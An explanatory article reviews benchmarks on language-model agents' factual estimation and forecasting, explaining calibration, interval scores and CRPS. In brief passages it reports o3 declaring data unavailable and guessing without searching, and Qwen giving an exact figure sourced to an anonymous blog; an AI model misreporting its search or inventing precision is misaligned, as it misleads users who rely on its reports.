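# How accurate are language-model agents at factual estimation and forecasting?

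## What a factual estimate is, how an agent makes one and how it is scored

A factual estimate is a number or range of numbers given as the value of a real-world quantity, such as the size of a market, the death toll of an earthquake or the tonnes of copper that mines will produce next year. People used to get such numbers from reference books, analysts or their own arithmetic. Many now ask a language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text how to produce more of it. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on language models. A model by itself answers from what it retained from training. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using the result of each action, such as running a web search or reading a page, to choose the next one until it gives an answer.

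How accurate these agents are depends on the task and on what counts as accurate. At least four different tasks are called estimation, and each tends to go wrong in a different way. A single number can be far from the true value, and a range can miss the true value or contain it only because the range is too wide to be useful.

### Finding, deriving, estimating, forecasting

Finding means locating a number that somebody has already published. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025), a set of research tasks with checked answers, gives the example of the total number of medical-device recalls that the US Food and Drug Administration has classified as Class II. The web usually holds too many candidates for such a number. Some are plainly wrong, but the more dangerous ones look credible and use a slightly different definition or are a year out of date. In the spring of 2025,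 the same researchers observed Gemini 2.5 Pro taking the wrong economic statistic from a document that also contained the right one. Sometimes no reliable source exists, and the agent should say so.

Deriving means using numbers on the web to work out one that isn't there. Bosse and colleagues give the example of how many accounts of international masters and grandmasters chess.com reported closing in 2024. The agent now needs a formula as well as the terms that go into it. If it finds each term correctly 90% of the time and the misses are independent, it gets all five terms of a five-term formula right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Bosse and colleagues raise the failure rate to the power of the number of terms, but they plainly mean the success rate. The mistake doesn't affect their advice that the best plan is often the one that needs the fewest numbers.

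Estimating, in the narrow sense, begins where published figures run out. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OPENESTIMATE*, found a neat way to produce such questions in bulk. They took large datasets and filtered them on randomly chosen conditions, which gives quantities like the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level within a certain range. The researchers can compute the true value, but it is unlikely that anyone ever printed it. A model has to reason from neighbouring facts, such as how weight varies with diabetes in general, and may lean on them too hard. (An agent that could download the survey and filter it would be back to deriving.)

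Agents can also give a more precise answer than the evidence supports. *DeepWeb-Bench* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about a figure that the company does not disclose. Qwen 3.6 Plus gave an exact number and cited an anonymous blog. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a wide range and explained how it had worked that out, which earned half marks. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly answered that the figure was not available.

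Forecasting means estimating a number that does not exist yet. One question in *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) is how many millions of ounces the world's silver supply will fall short by in 2025; the answer turned out to be 117.6. An agent can read every source correctly and still be wrong, because later events can change the outcome. Researchers often test forecasting on events that have already happened, which creates a risk of leakage, where information about the answer reaches a model that is not supposed to have it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two routes: later information can slip into the material the agent consults, or the outcome can already be in the model's training text.

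Which of these tasks an agent faces depends as much on what it can recall or look up as on how the question is worded. Another sample question in *QuantSightBench* asks how much climate finance developed nations agreed to provide each year by 2035. Governments settled on 300 billion dollars in November 2024, before the earliest news article the agents could search, so the agents had to find an existing figure rather than forecast one. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (2026) describes an experiment that included five problems meant to require rough estimation, but the models recalled the answers from training or looked them up.

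### One question, step by step

One of the deriving questions from Xie and colleagues is how much gross profit the Chinese carmaker BYD makes per vehicle. The agent first plans how to calculate it. It can multiply the car business's revenue by its gross margin, then divide by the number of cars delivered, so it needs three numbers.

Next, the agent searches the web. The agents that Bosse and colleagues built had two tools, one that ran a Google search and returned links with short extracts, and one that fetched the text of a page. All the leading models of spring 2025 sometimes put a long query in quotation marks, which restricts the search to exact matches and returns nothing.

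Then the agent has to choose a page. For BYD, the company's own filings are better than a news story, which is better than a blog. Xie and colleagues grade sources on roughly this scale. They rank official disclosures highest, then research with a published method, then reputable media, and finally informal or unverified material.

On the right pages, the agent finds revenue of 602 billion yuan for the car business, a gross margin of 20.2% and 4.27 million passenger cars. It also finds revenue of 777 billion yuan for the whole company. If a news article gives a higher number of vehicles because it also counts buses and trucks, the agent has to reconcile the two counts, mostly by working out which definition fits the question, and it shouldn't average them.

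Many agents write themselves a short note between actions. The instructions in *MiroFlow* (2026), an open-source research agent, tell the model to sum up what it knows before each tool call, identify what is "missing, uncertain, or unreliable", and then call exactly one tool. They also tell it not to fill gaps with guesses.

The correct calculation is 602 billion × 0.202 ÷ 4.27 million, or about 28,500 yuan per car. GPT-5.5 found all three inputs but applied the margin to the whole company's revenue, which gives about 36,800 yuan, 29% too high. (Xie and colleagues describe the error as 34% below the reference answer, but their own inputs don't support that figure.) Such errors seem to be common. Two annotators sorted 500 failed answers by cause and attributed only 12–14% of them to not finding an available source. Among the failed answers from the four strongest models, the largest group,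 31%, had the right inputs but combined them incorrectly.

Researchers limit how long an agent can work on a task. Bosse and colleagues allowed 50 actions, while Xie and colleagues allowed 200 tool uses or 30 minutes. More often, though, agents stop too early. On one task, OpenAI's o3 immediately wrote that the data were unavailable and gave a guess without searching.

The agent's last step is to give a range. Qin and Andriushchenko instruct their agents to give a lower bound, a median and an upper bound, to rely only on articles they have judged relevant, and to fall back on prior knowledge "with wide intervals" if they find none. For BYD, with all three inputs from company filings, an agent might reasonably say 27,500 to 29,500 yuan. No step in the loop computes the width of that range. As *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* points out, a model's stated 90% range is its own judgement of its uncertainty,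 not a confidence interval calculated from a sample.

Xu and colleagues write the whole procedure in a few symbols. The agent begins in a state s₀, which holds the question and the information available. At step k it picks an action aₖ, gets back an observation oₖ, and updates its state:

sₖ₊₁ = u(sₖ, aₖ, oₖ)

After the last step, the agent turns its final state into a forecast. The same description covers a model working from memory, which takes one step and can only answer.

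### A Fermi question with numbers

A Fermi question, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is about a quantity that nobody has measured directly. One answers it by breaking it into parts that can be estimated, often only to the nearest power of ten. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) uses Fermi questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. One example is how many feet of wrapping it would take to label enough soup cans to fill an Olympic swimming pool, if each can has a radius of 2 inches and a height of 6 inches.

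A pool 50 metres long, 25 wide and 2 deep holds 2,500 cubic metres, or 2.5 million litres. A can holds π × 2² × 6 ≈ 75 cubic inches, about 1.24 litres, so roughly 2 million cans fit in the pool, ignoring the gaps between them. Each label goes once round the can, which takes 2π × 2 ≈ 12.6 inches, or 1.05 feet, so the total is about 2.1 million feet. The answer key gives 10⁶.

On a logarithmic scale the multiplication and division become addition and subtraction. In powers of ten, the sum is 6.40 for the pool, minus 0.09 for the can, plus 0.02 for the label, which gives 6.33. Errors add up in the same way:

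- Taking the pool to be 3 metres deep adds 0.18.
- Mistaking the can's radius for its diameter quadruples the number of cans (+0.60) but halves each label (−0.30), for a net error of +0.30. The same mistake enters twice and partly cancels.
- Converting a cubic metre to 100 litres, when it is 1,000, subtracts a full 1.00.

An agent that made all three mistakes would be off by −0.52 and would answer about 640,000 feet. The dropped zero outweighs the other two mistakes combined. In general, if each factor is typically off by s in powers of ten and the errors are independent, the product of n factors is typically off by s√n. If five factors are each off by a factor of two (s = 0.30), the answer is typically off by a factor of about 5. If all five errors are in the same direction, it is off by a factor of 32.

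*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measures error on this scale, as the logarithm of the estimate minus the logarithm of the true value. It counts an answer as right to the order of magnitude if the two are within 0.5 of each other, and as catastrophic if they differ by more than 2, a factor of a hundred. By that measure the soup-can answer has an error of 0.33 even though its arithmetic is correct, because the key records only the power of ten. Keys can also be wrong. Another of Epstein and colleagues' questions is how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and its key is 10¹³. The state covers about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny is 19 millimetres across, so the true figure is around 3 × 10¹⁴, about thirty times the key.

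An obvious remedy for rough estimates is to ask many times and average. Fortuna and Bertalanič show what this can and cannot do by splitting the error of a single answer into three parts:

error = μ + c + u

Here μ is the model's overall tendency to guess high or low, c is the extra error that all of its answers to this particular question share, and u is the scatter from one attempt to the next. Let A be the variance of c across questions and B the average variance of u. The expected squared error of the average of N independent attempts is then

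μ² + A + B/N

Averaging shrinks only the last term. If every attempt relies on the same wrong assumption about the pool, averaging a thousand attempts won't remove the resulting error. In their experiment on 15 small models that anyone can download, averaging thirty answers cut the error by a median of 1.7%.

### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

A point estimate, a single number given as the best guess, can be scored simply as right or wrong. Bosse and colleagues give 1 or 0. In tasks that involve finding a number, an answer scores 1 only if the number is correct, an extract from the page supports it, and the source is at least as reliable as the one the researchers used. When near misses deserve some credit, the usual measure is the absolute error, the distance between the estimate and the truth, averaged over questions. This average means little when the questions use different units,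 such as kilograms and dollars. Renda and colleagues therefore divide a model's error by the error of an estimate based on five randomly drawn records from the relevant population. A ratio below 1 means that the model's estimate was more accurate than the one based on five records.

An interval, a lower and an upper bound meant to contain the true value with a stated probability, calls for different measures. Coverage is the share of questions on which it does contain it:

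coverage = (number of questions with lower ≤ truth ≤ upper) ÷ (number of questions)

Calibration is the agreement between an agent's stated confidence and how often its answers prove right. If an agent gives 90% ranges for 200 questions, about 180 of them should contain the true value, and if only 130 do, the agent is overconfident. Calibration applies to probabilities too, so about 70% of the events to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen.

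Coverage alone doesn't show that an agent's intervals are useful. The range from minus infinity to plus infinity contains every possible answer, so it has perfect coverage but is uninformative. An agent that gave this range on nine questions out of ten and an absurd range on the tenth would reach exactly 90% coverage and look perfectly calibrated. Evaluating intervals therefore also requires measuring sharpness, which is how narrow they are. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), the standard work on the subject, states the aim as the greatest possible sharpness subject to calibration. Conformal prediction, a method that widens intervals by an amount learned from past errors, can correct an overconfident agent's coverage, though it usually makes the intervals less sharp.

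Coverage and average width can mislead even when reported together. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series whose next value is sometimes easy to predict and sometimes very hard, and compared ways of drawing 95% intervals for it, with 100,000 intervals each. The usual method, which takes the middle 95% of the true distribution at each moment, had a coverage of 95.01% and an average width of 4.00. Another method, designed to minimize average width, had a coverage of 94.98% and an average width of 3.79. It achieved the smaller average by shrinking the interval to a single point when the uncertainty was greatest, so anyone relying on it would have had no warning at those moments.

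### Proper scoring rules

What exposes the rival method is a score that combines width and misses in the right proportion. A proper scoring rule is a score that a forecaster optimises, on average, by reporting true beliefs. The property is easiest to see with yes-or-no questions, for which the usual choice is the Brier score. If p is the stated probability and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, then over N questions

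Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, and being certain and wrong scores 1. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while saying 100% gives 0.30 and saying 50% gives 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If the score were the distance between p and o, without the square, saying 70% would give an expected score of 0.42 and saying 100% would give 0.30. That makes the rule improper, and it would train both human and machine forecasters to exaggerate.

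Papers differ in two scoring conventions, which can confuse readers who compare them. Gneiting and Raftery treat higher scores as better, while most of the recent literature treats lower scores as better, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). The original Brier score adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", so it is twice the version that counts only one of them.

For ranges the counterpart is the interval score, also known as the Winkler score. Let l and u be the lower and upper bounds and x the true value, and let α be the probability that the range leaves out, so that α = 0.1 for a 90% range. The score is

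(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which x falls outside the range)

and again lower is better. At 90% confidence 2/α is 20, so each unit of miss costs as much as twenty units of width. Suppose that the true value is a billion, or 9 in powers of ten:

| Stated 90% range, in powers of ten | Width | Penalty for missing 9 | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | 2 | 20 × 1 = 20 | 22 |
| 5 to 9 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
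| 8.5 to 9.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 to 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The range of 5 to 9 is twice as wide as 6 to 8 but scores far better, because it just includes the true value. The range of 0 to 30 also includes the true value, but it is so wide that it scores worse than 6 to 8, which misses it. An infinitely wide range would score infinity, the worst possible score.

The factor of 20 makes the score proper. Moving the upper bound outwards by a tiny amount d adds d to the penalty, but reduces it by 20d whenever the truth lies above the bound. The move therefore improves the expected score as long as the forecaster thinks the chance of that is more than 1 in 20, so the best upper bound has 5% of the probability above it. The same reasoning puts 5% below the lower bound, which leaves the forecaster's true 90% range between them. In Gneiting and Raftery's simulation, the usual method scores 9.55 on this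 measure (with the sign reversed, so that lower is better) and the method with deceptively narrow ranges scores 10.64.

### Why large quantities are scored on logarithms

The scores in the table would be quite different in ordinary units. A range from a million to a hundred million, with a true value of a billion, would score about 18 billion, while a range of 40 to 60, with a true value of 70, would score 20 + 20 × 10 = 220. The first question would almost entirely determine the average of the two, and a single question about national output would dominate the average of a whole test in the same way. When the scores are calculated on logarithms, they are 22 and about 1.5, so both questions affect the average.

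Qin and Andriushchenko score their forecasts by putting the logarithms of the bounds and of the true value into the formula for the interval score. The score is still proper because taking logarithms keeps numbers in the same order, so the bound with 5% of the probability above it still has 5% above it afterwards. Equal ratios now count equally, so being out by a factor of two brings the same penalty for a town's population as for a country's.

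Logarithmic error does not suit every quantity. Zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, which is a problem for a quantity such as a silver deficit that could turn out to be a surplus. A 10% error is only 0.04 in powers of ten, but it would matter a great deal to someone trading gold. Scores in natural logarithms are also 2.3 times as large as scores in powers of ten, so scores from papers that use different bases must be converted before they are compared.

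### Scoring a whole distribution

Some agents give a complete probability distribution, which says how likely the quantity is to fall below any given value. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, handles these. If F(y) is the stated probability that the quantity is at most y, and x is the true value, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

where 1{y ≥ x} is 1 when y is at least x and 0 otherwise. In words, every possible threshold y becomes a yes-or-no question ("will the number be at most y?"), each of these gets a Brier score, and the integral adds them all up. An equivalent form is easier to calculate:

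CRPS = E|X − x| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are two independent draws from the stated distribution, and E stands for the average. The first term is the forecast's average distance from the truth, and the second is subtracted as credit for admitting uncertainty. Suppose the truth is 9 and an agent puts half its probability on 7 and half on 9. The first term is 1 and the second is 0.5, so the score is 0.5. An agent that said 8 would score 1. The CRPS of a single number is its absolute error, so point estimates and full distributions can be reported in one table, in the units of the question.

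The *evals* page of FutureSearch, the company behind *Deep Research Bench*, reports a forecasting test run between June and August 2026. The test used the Brier score for 2,015 yes-or-no questions and the ranked probability score, which is closely related to the CRPS, for 371 numerical ones. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only between forecasters who faced exactly the same questions. A Brier score of 0.11 on one set may reflect less skill than 0.20 on another if the events in the first were easier to predict.

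## Estimating from memory: tests without web search

Tests without web search leave out most of what an agent does, but they show what it can estimate from memory when its searches find nothing. They also provide much of the evidence on whether the ranges models give for their estimates can be trusted.

### Fermi questions from 2021 to 2026

In 2021, Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues, in *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, collected 928 Fermi questions from websites, quizzes and olympiads, and set aside 558 of them for testing. They tried out T5, a Google language model, after training it further on Fermi questions with worked solutions. Their scoring follows the Science Olympiad, where an answer loses a third of the marks for each power of ten by which it is off:

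score = max(0, 1 − ⅓ × |log₁₀(estimate ÷ reference answer)|)

T5's best average score was 0.21, slightly below the 0.22 it would have scored by answering 1,000 to every question. A much simpler network, which turned the wording of a question straight into a number, reached 0.32, which still corresponds to an average miss of about two powers of ten. The real average was probably worse, because the score treats all misses of three or more powers of ten alike. Even when Kalyan and colleagues supplied exactly the facts needed, the best score was 0.36.

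Some good answers were accidental. To estimate how many people are in the air over Europe at any moment, T5 multiplied 10,000 airborne people by 10 "stations in Europe" and got 100,000. The calculation makes no sense, but it scored 0.98 because the reference answer is 85,090. To estimate the number of jelly beans in a bucket, T5 used a sensible method, dividing the volume of the bucket by the volume of a jelly bean. But it used a volume of about a seventh of a litre for the bucket, so it answered 10 instead of 5,583 and scored zero.

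In 2026, Fortuna and Bertalanič asked their 15 downloadable models 529 of the same test questions. The models have between 3 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). Depending on the model, a single answer was within half a power of ten (a factor of about 3) of the reference on 12–34% of the questions, and off by more than a factor of 100 on 30–63%. The median error over all answers was 1.86 powers of ten, a factor of about 70.

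That looks like very little progress in five years, but Fortuna and Bertalanič switched off the models' extended reasoning and tested none of the leading commercial systems, so the result is weak evidence about the best current AI. The reference answers are also rough, and an audit flagged 5.5% of them as possibly wrong.

The experiment does show a clear pattern in the errors. All 15 models guessed too high for small quantities and too low for large ones, with the crossover at around two million. For a true value of ten billion, the fitted trends imply guesses too low by a factor of roughly 6 for the least affected model and 60 for the most affected. People's judgements of size also drift towards the middle of the range they are used to.

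Fortuna and Bertalanič tried several remedies. In one, the models only listed the factors of the calculation and a program multiplied them. The share of answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. The errors came from the models' choice of factors, not their arithmetic, and the product of several wrong factors can be further from the truth than a single wrong guess.

In another experiment, copies of the same model read one another's answers and revised their own. In teams of five, two rounds of revision reduced disagreement by 93%, but the error that the copies shared did not change. Agreement among copies of a model therefore doesn't show that their answer is accurate. Teams of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of identical copies, but no mixed team did better than a team made up only of the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b.

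### Ranges for Fermi questions

A guess that is wrong by a factor of 70 may do little harm if it comes with a suitably wide range. Epstein and colleagues tested this in October 2025 with FermiEval, a set of 500 Science Olympiad questions. The model gives two whole numbers, L and U, and its range runs from 10^L to 10^U. It can give the same number twice if it is confident enough in a single power of ten. The researchers asked for ranges at confidence levels of 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8%.

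On average, the 99% ranges contained the answer only about 65% of the time. Asking for more confidence made little difference. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when the researchers asked for 90% confidence, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

Its interval scores support the same conclusion. A miss of a given size is penalized ten times as heavily at the 99% level as at the 90% level, so a model that gave identical ranges at both would see its total penalty rise tenfold. GPT-4o mini's average score went from 27.9 to 237.6, 8.5 times as high, so asking for 99% did little to reduce how far its ranges missed.

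These results come from small models that were already dated at the time. Epstein and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small version of Grok, and three weaker models that anyone can download. (They call the Grok model Grok 3 mini in their text but Grok 4 Fast in their table of scores.) They told the models to keep each response under 256 tokens (roughly 200 words), which leaves little room to work through a problem. Errors in the answer key, such as the one about pennies covering Pennsylvania, must account for some of the misses. But if the key is about as reliable as the one that Fortuna and Bertalanič audited, these errors explain only a small part of the shortfall of 34 percentage points.

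Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, had already reported that models don't adjust their ranges to the confidence requested. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini several thousand numerical questions on finance, medicine and general knowledge, and asked for ranges at five confidence levels between 60% and 95%. They found no correlation between confidence level and range width, even though the instructions explained how the two are related. This is weaker evidence than FermiEval's coverage figures, because the answers to the finance questions alone run from minus 2 billion to 81 billion. If the researchers pooled the raw widths, a few enormous ranges could have hidden a real tendency to give wider ranges at higher confidence levels.

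### Statistics that nobody has published

Fermi questions are somewhat artificial, and many have been on the web for years. The questions in Renda and colleagues' OpenEstimate benchmark are closer to what an analyst might ask. The benchmark has 178 statistics: 43 about jobs advertised on the recruitment site Glassdoor, 61 about companies in the PitchBook investment database, and 74 from NHANES, a large US health survey.

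Each question has up to three randomly chosen conditions. Renda and colleagues kept a question only if enough records met the conditions, and if the average of those records differed from that of the whole dataset by at least 5% and by more than its own standard error. Without this minimum difference, a model could ignore the conditions and still do well. Nineteen of the 178 statistics have no conditions, and some of those have surely appeared in print.

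The model answers with a probability distribution for the true value. Statisticians call such a distribution a prior when it describes beliefs held before seeing data. Renda and colleagues' main result is that the central estimate of a model's prior is about as accurate as the average of five random samples. For example, if weights within a group of adults typically vary by 20 kg, the average of five people drawn at random is typically off by 20/√5, or about 9 kg. The model's estimate of the group's average weight would be off by about as much. Five people would be too few for a published survey, but an estimate that accurate is far better than no information.

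Renda and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o3-mini, o4-mini, Qwen3-235B and two Llama models. They give detailed win rates for o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025:

| Source of the statistics | Model alone closer than 5 records | Model alone closer than 30 records | Model plus 5 records closer than 5 records alone | Model plus 30 records closer than 30 records alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glassdoor (jobs) | 37.0% | 8.7% | 71.4% | 70.5% |
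| PitchBook (companies) | 50.8% | 50.8% | 69.6% | 81.6% |
| NHANES (health) | 74.3% | 37.8% | 70.4% | 50.4% |

On jobs, o4-mini's estimate was usually worse than the average of five advertisements. Yet adding that estimate to the five advertisements gave a better answer about 71% of the time. To see how a poor prior can help, suppose that it is worth k records and that there are n real ones. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the best combination weights each source by what it is worth:

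combined estimate = (k × prior estimate + n × sample average) ÷ (k + n)

The combination is then as accurate as k + n records. In the body weight example, adding a prior worth five people to data from five people lowers the typical error from 9 kg to 20/√10, or 6.3 kg. With data from thirty people, the same prior only lowers it from 3.7 kg to 3.4 kg. The health results fit this pattern, since the prior helped in 70% of cases with five records but only about half with thirty.

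On the job questions, the prior alone beat thirty records only 9% of the time, yet adding it to those records still helped 70% of the time. A prior that is less accurate than the records can still improve the combined estimate if it moves it in the right direction and not too far. Suppose the true average salary is $75,000, thirty advertisements average $80,000 and the model estimates $60,000. The model's error is three times as large, but if its stated uncertainty is wide enough that it gets only a tenth of the weight, the combined estimate is $78,000, which is closer than the advertisements alone. With half the weight, the combined estimate would be $70,000 and the benefit would disappear. Renda and colleagues found that the models were underconfident on the job questions, so their priors probably did get little weight. The win rate also counts any improvement, however small, so some of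 these gains may matter little in practice.

The company results are also odd because estimates based on thirty records were no harder for o4-mini to beat than estimates based on five. This may be because a few companies raise enormous sums, so a sample's average is far too high if it includes one of them and too low if it doesn't. A prior avoids this error because it doesn't depend on which companies are sampled.

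Win rates also don't show how large the errors were. Most of the models' average errors were no smaller than those of the five-record baseline, so the models must sometimes have been badly wrong. On the CRPS, which measures the error of the whole distribution, o4-mini's error was 2.4 times the baseline's on jobs, 17% larger on health and about the same on companies. The models' ranges for companies were too narrow. Even for the best models, the range had to extend three standard deviations either side of the central estimate to include 80% of the true values, compared with 1.3 for well-calibrated, bell-shaped priors.

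### Ranges from larger and newer models

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, ran a similar test on more capable models. They drew up 400 questions, 100 each from NHANES, Glassdoor, an international collection of health statistics and a dataset on personality traits by country. The models had to answer each question with an estimate and a 95% range. Nine of the eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, can reason at length before they answer. Hobor and colleagues ran these at low, medium and high effort where those settings were available. The other two, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, answered without extended reasoning.

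The models' 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and the effort level. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the best at 42.6%, while the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was at 9.5%. The larger models' estimates were also more accurate. The median error was about 16–21% for Gemini 3 Pro, about 23% for Opus 4.5 and around 90% for Haiku.

Reasoning for longer had no consistent effect. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium effort, and barely changed at high effort. GPT-4.1, which used no extended reasoning, also had a median error of 39%. For the reasoning models as a group, more effort widened the ranges relative to the estimates but did not significantly improve their coverage.

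Some of the figures for low effort are misleading. DeepSeek-Reasoner failed to answer 89% of the questions at that setting because it used up its whole allowance on reasoning. Its median error of 6% was by far the lowest of any model, but the questions it did answer were probably the easy ones. At high effort it answered every question, and its median error was 24%.

The models did worst on the US health survey, where one question was what percentage of Americans have smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. They guessed far too low, with a median guess of 18.0% against a median true value of 40.3%. Hobor and colleagues also compared the models with a rule of always guessing 50%. The models beat it 97.5% of the time when the true value was below 20%, but only 57.8% of the time when it was above 50%. This gap is partly due to the rule being easier to beat when the true value is low,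 even for a model that always guesses low. Any guess below 50% beats the rule if the true value is 10%, while only guesses between 50% and 70% beat it if the true value is 60%.

Renda and colleagues used the same health survey but found that their models tended to guess too high. The two findings may be compatible, because many of Renda and colleagues' health questions are about averages such as weight or cholesterol, while the low guesses that Hobor and colleagues describe are for percentages of people. Either way, a user can't apply one correction, such as raising every estimate from memory.

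Part of the shortfall in coverage may come from the wording. Hobor and colleagues asked for a "95% confidence interval", which in a survey report normally means the margin of error due to sampling. For a survey of 500 people, that margin is at most about four percentage points. A model that imitated such reports would give a range of that size even if it had no idea of the true figure. One sample question asks how many Germans are "extremely high in Conscientiousness" without giving a cut-off, but a careful person would widen the range to allow for that, so the ambiguity is only a partial excuse. Wording is unlikely to account for most of a gap of more than 50 points, especially as models also gave much too narrow ranges on FermiEval, where the instructions were clearer.

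In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) got results that seem to contradict all this. They gave models tests that psychologists had designed to reveal human biases, including a quiz that asks for 90% ranges. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, answered all ten of their questions about beliefs rationally, including two about overconfidence. But tests written decades ago are likely to be in a model's training text, and a model that has memorized the answers can give narrow ranges and be right.

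### Stating a probability instead of a range

Models do much better on some tests that fix the range and ask for the probability. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) built one called LifeEval in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Given a person's sex and current age, the model guesses the age at death and says how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues compute the real probability from US life tables, which removes the luck involved in scoring guesses against individual deaths.

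The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time on average. The five reasoning models, among them o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 54.2%, and the six ordinary chat models averaged 52.8%. The two groups differed much more in their stated confidence, which averaged 53.5% for the reasoning models, close to their actual accuracy, and 66.5% for the chat models. Claude 3 Haiku, the most overconfident chat model, was right 53% of the time with a stated confidence of 80%.

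Across all eleven models, confidence varied too little with difficulty. When a guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true chance of being right was 9.6%. When it had to be within twenty years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. Any single figure for how overconfident models are therefore depends on how hard the questions are.

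LifeEval's good results for reasoning models don't necessarily conflict with the poor results from Hobor and colleagues. Life tables are public, and the models may have learned them in training, which would improve both their guesses and their probabilities. Reasoning models also differ from chat models in other ways, so isolating the effect of reasoning requires varying the reasoning effort within a single model, as Hobor and colleagues did.

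ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, did this for GPT-5 as part of a test of 15 models published in July. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions of four kinds and kept them private. Some require mental simulation of objects, some require exact arithmetic and some ask for a particular word in a famous book, such as the fifth word of the seventh chapter of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*. The rest are practically unknowable, like the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The model picks one of four options and says how likely it is to be right. Guessing at random and saying 25% gives a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models scored worse than that.

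The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as good judgement of one's own accuracy. One way to separate them is to work out what a model would have scored if it had stated the same probability every time, namely its overall share of right answers. For a share a, that score is a × (1 − a). The last column of the table gives it for four of the models and for a human volunteer:

| Who answered | Share right | Brier score | Score if always stating that share |
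|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The top three have nearly the same Brier score, but for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right more often, while the volunteer was better at telling good answers from bad ones and scored half of what a constant probability would have scored. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored much better if it had said 55% every time. The volunteer was only one person, though, and had internet access and a minute per question.

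GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. These differences are not much larger than the variation between runs, but the pattern resembles the one Hobor and colleagues found for GPT-5.2, which improved somewhat from low to medium effort but not beyond that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview are the most capable models in the tests described here, and their makers have since released newer ones.

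Stated probabilities can also be incoherent. The probabilities of four mutually exclusive options should add up to 100%. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the average total was between 135% and 243%, depending on how the researchers asked, when they presented each option as the user's answer, and between 198% and 315% when they presented it as the model's own. A user who asks "how sure are you?" about an answer the model has just given is using the second format, which gave the worse results.

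### How people do

Bahaj and colleagues took their approach from psychology experiments that asked people for ranges. They cite Alpert and Raiffa (1982) for asking for ranges around a best guess, and Soll and Klayman (2004) for counting how many ranges contain the truth. People's ranges are also too narrow. In many of these experiments, 90% ranges contain the right answer only about half the time.

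The gap between that 50% and the 9–44% of Hobor and colleagues doesn't show that people are better calibrated, because the tasks are too different. The stated confidence levels differ (90% and 95%). The human experiments mostly use general-knowledge questions, while the models had to estimate such things as the share of a particular group with a particular condition. Given the hard-easy effect, harder questions could make either side look worse. FermiEval's 65% at the 99% level is no easier to compare, since a range in whole powers of ten is a much coarser answer than a date or a distance. The experiments do support the conclusion that both people and models give ranges that are much too narrow.

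For a fair comparison, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave people and models the same yes-or-no questions in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*. The people, recruited online, answered ten questions each. They got 66% right and thought they had got 70% right. The five models, which are now old, overestimated their accuracy by 20–60 percentage points. People also rated their confidence as "50:50" for nearly 35% of their answers, while the models seldom reported confidence that low.

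Human overconfidence also varies greatly with the question format. People were only 4 points overconfident on yes-or-no questions, but they are often 40 points overconfident when asked for a 90% range. The questions differ here too, so format may not be the whole reason. Still, a model's good record on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence that its numerical ranges can be trusted.

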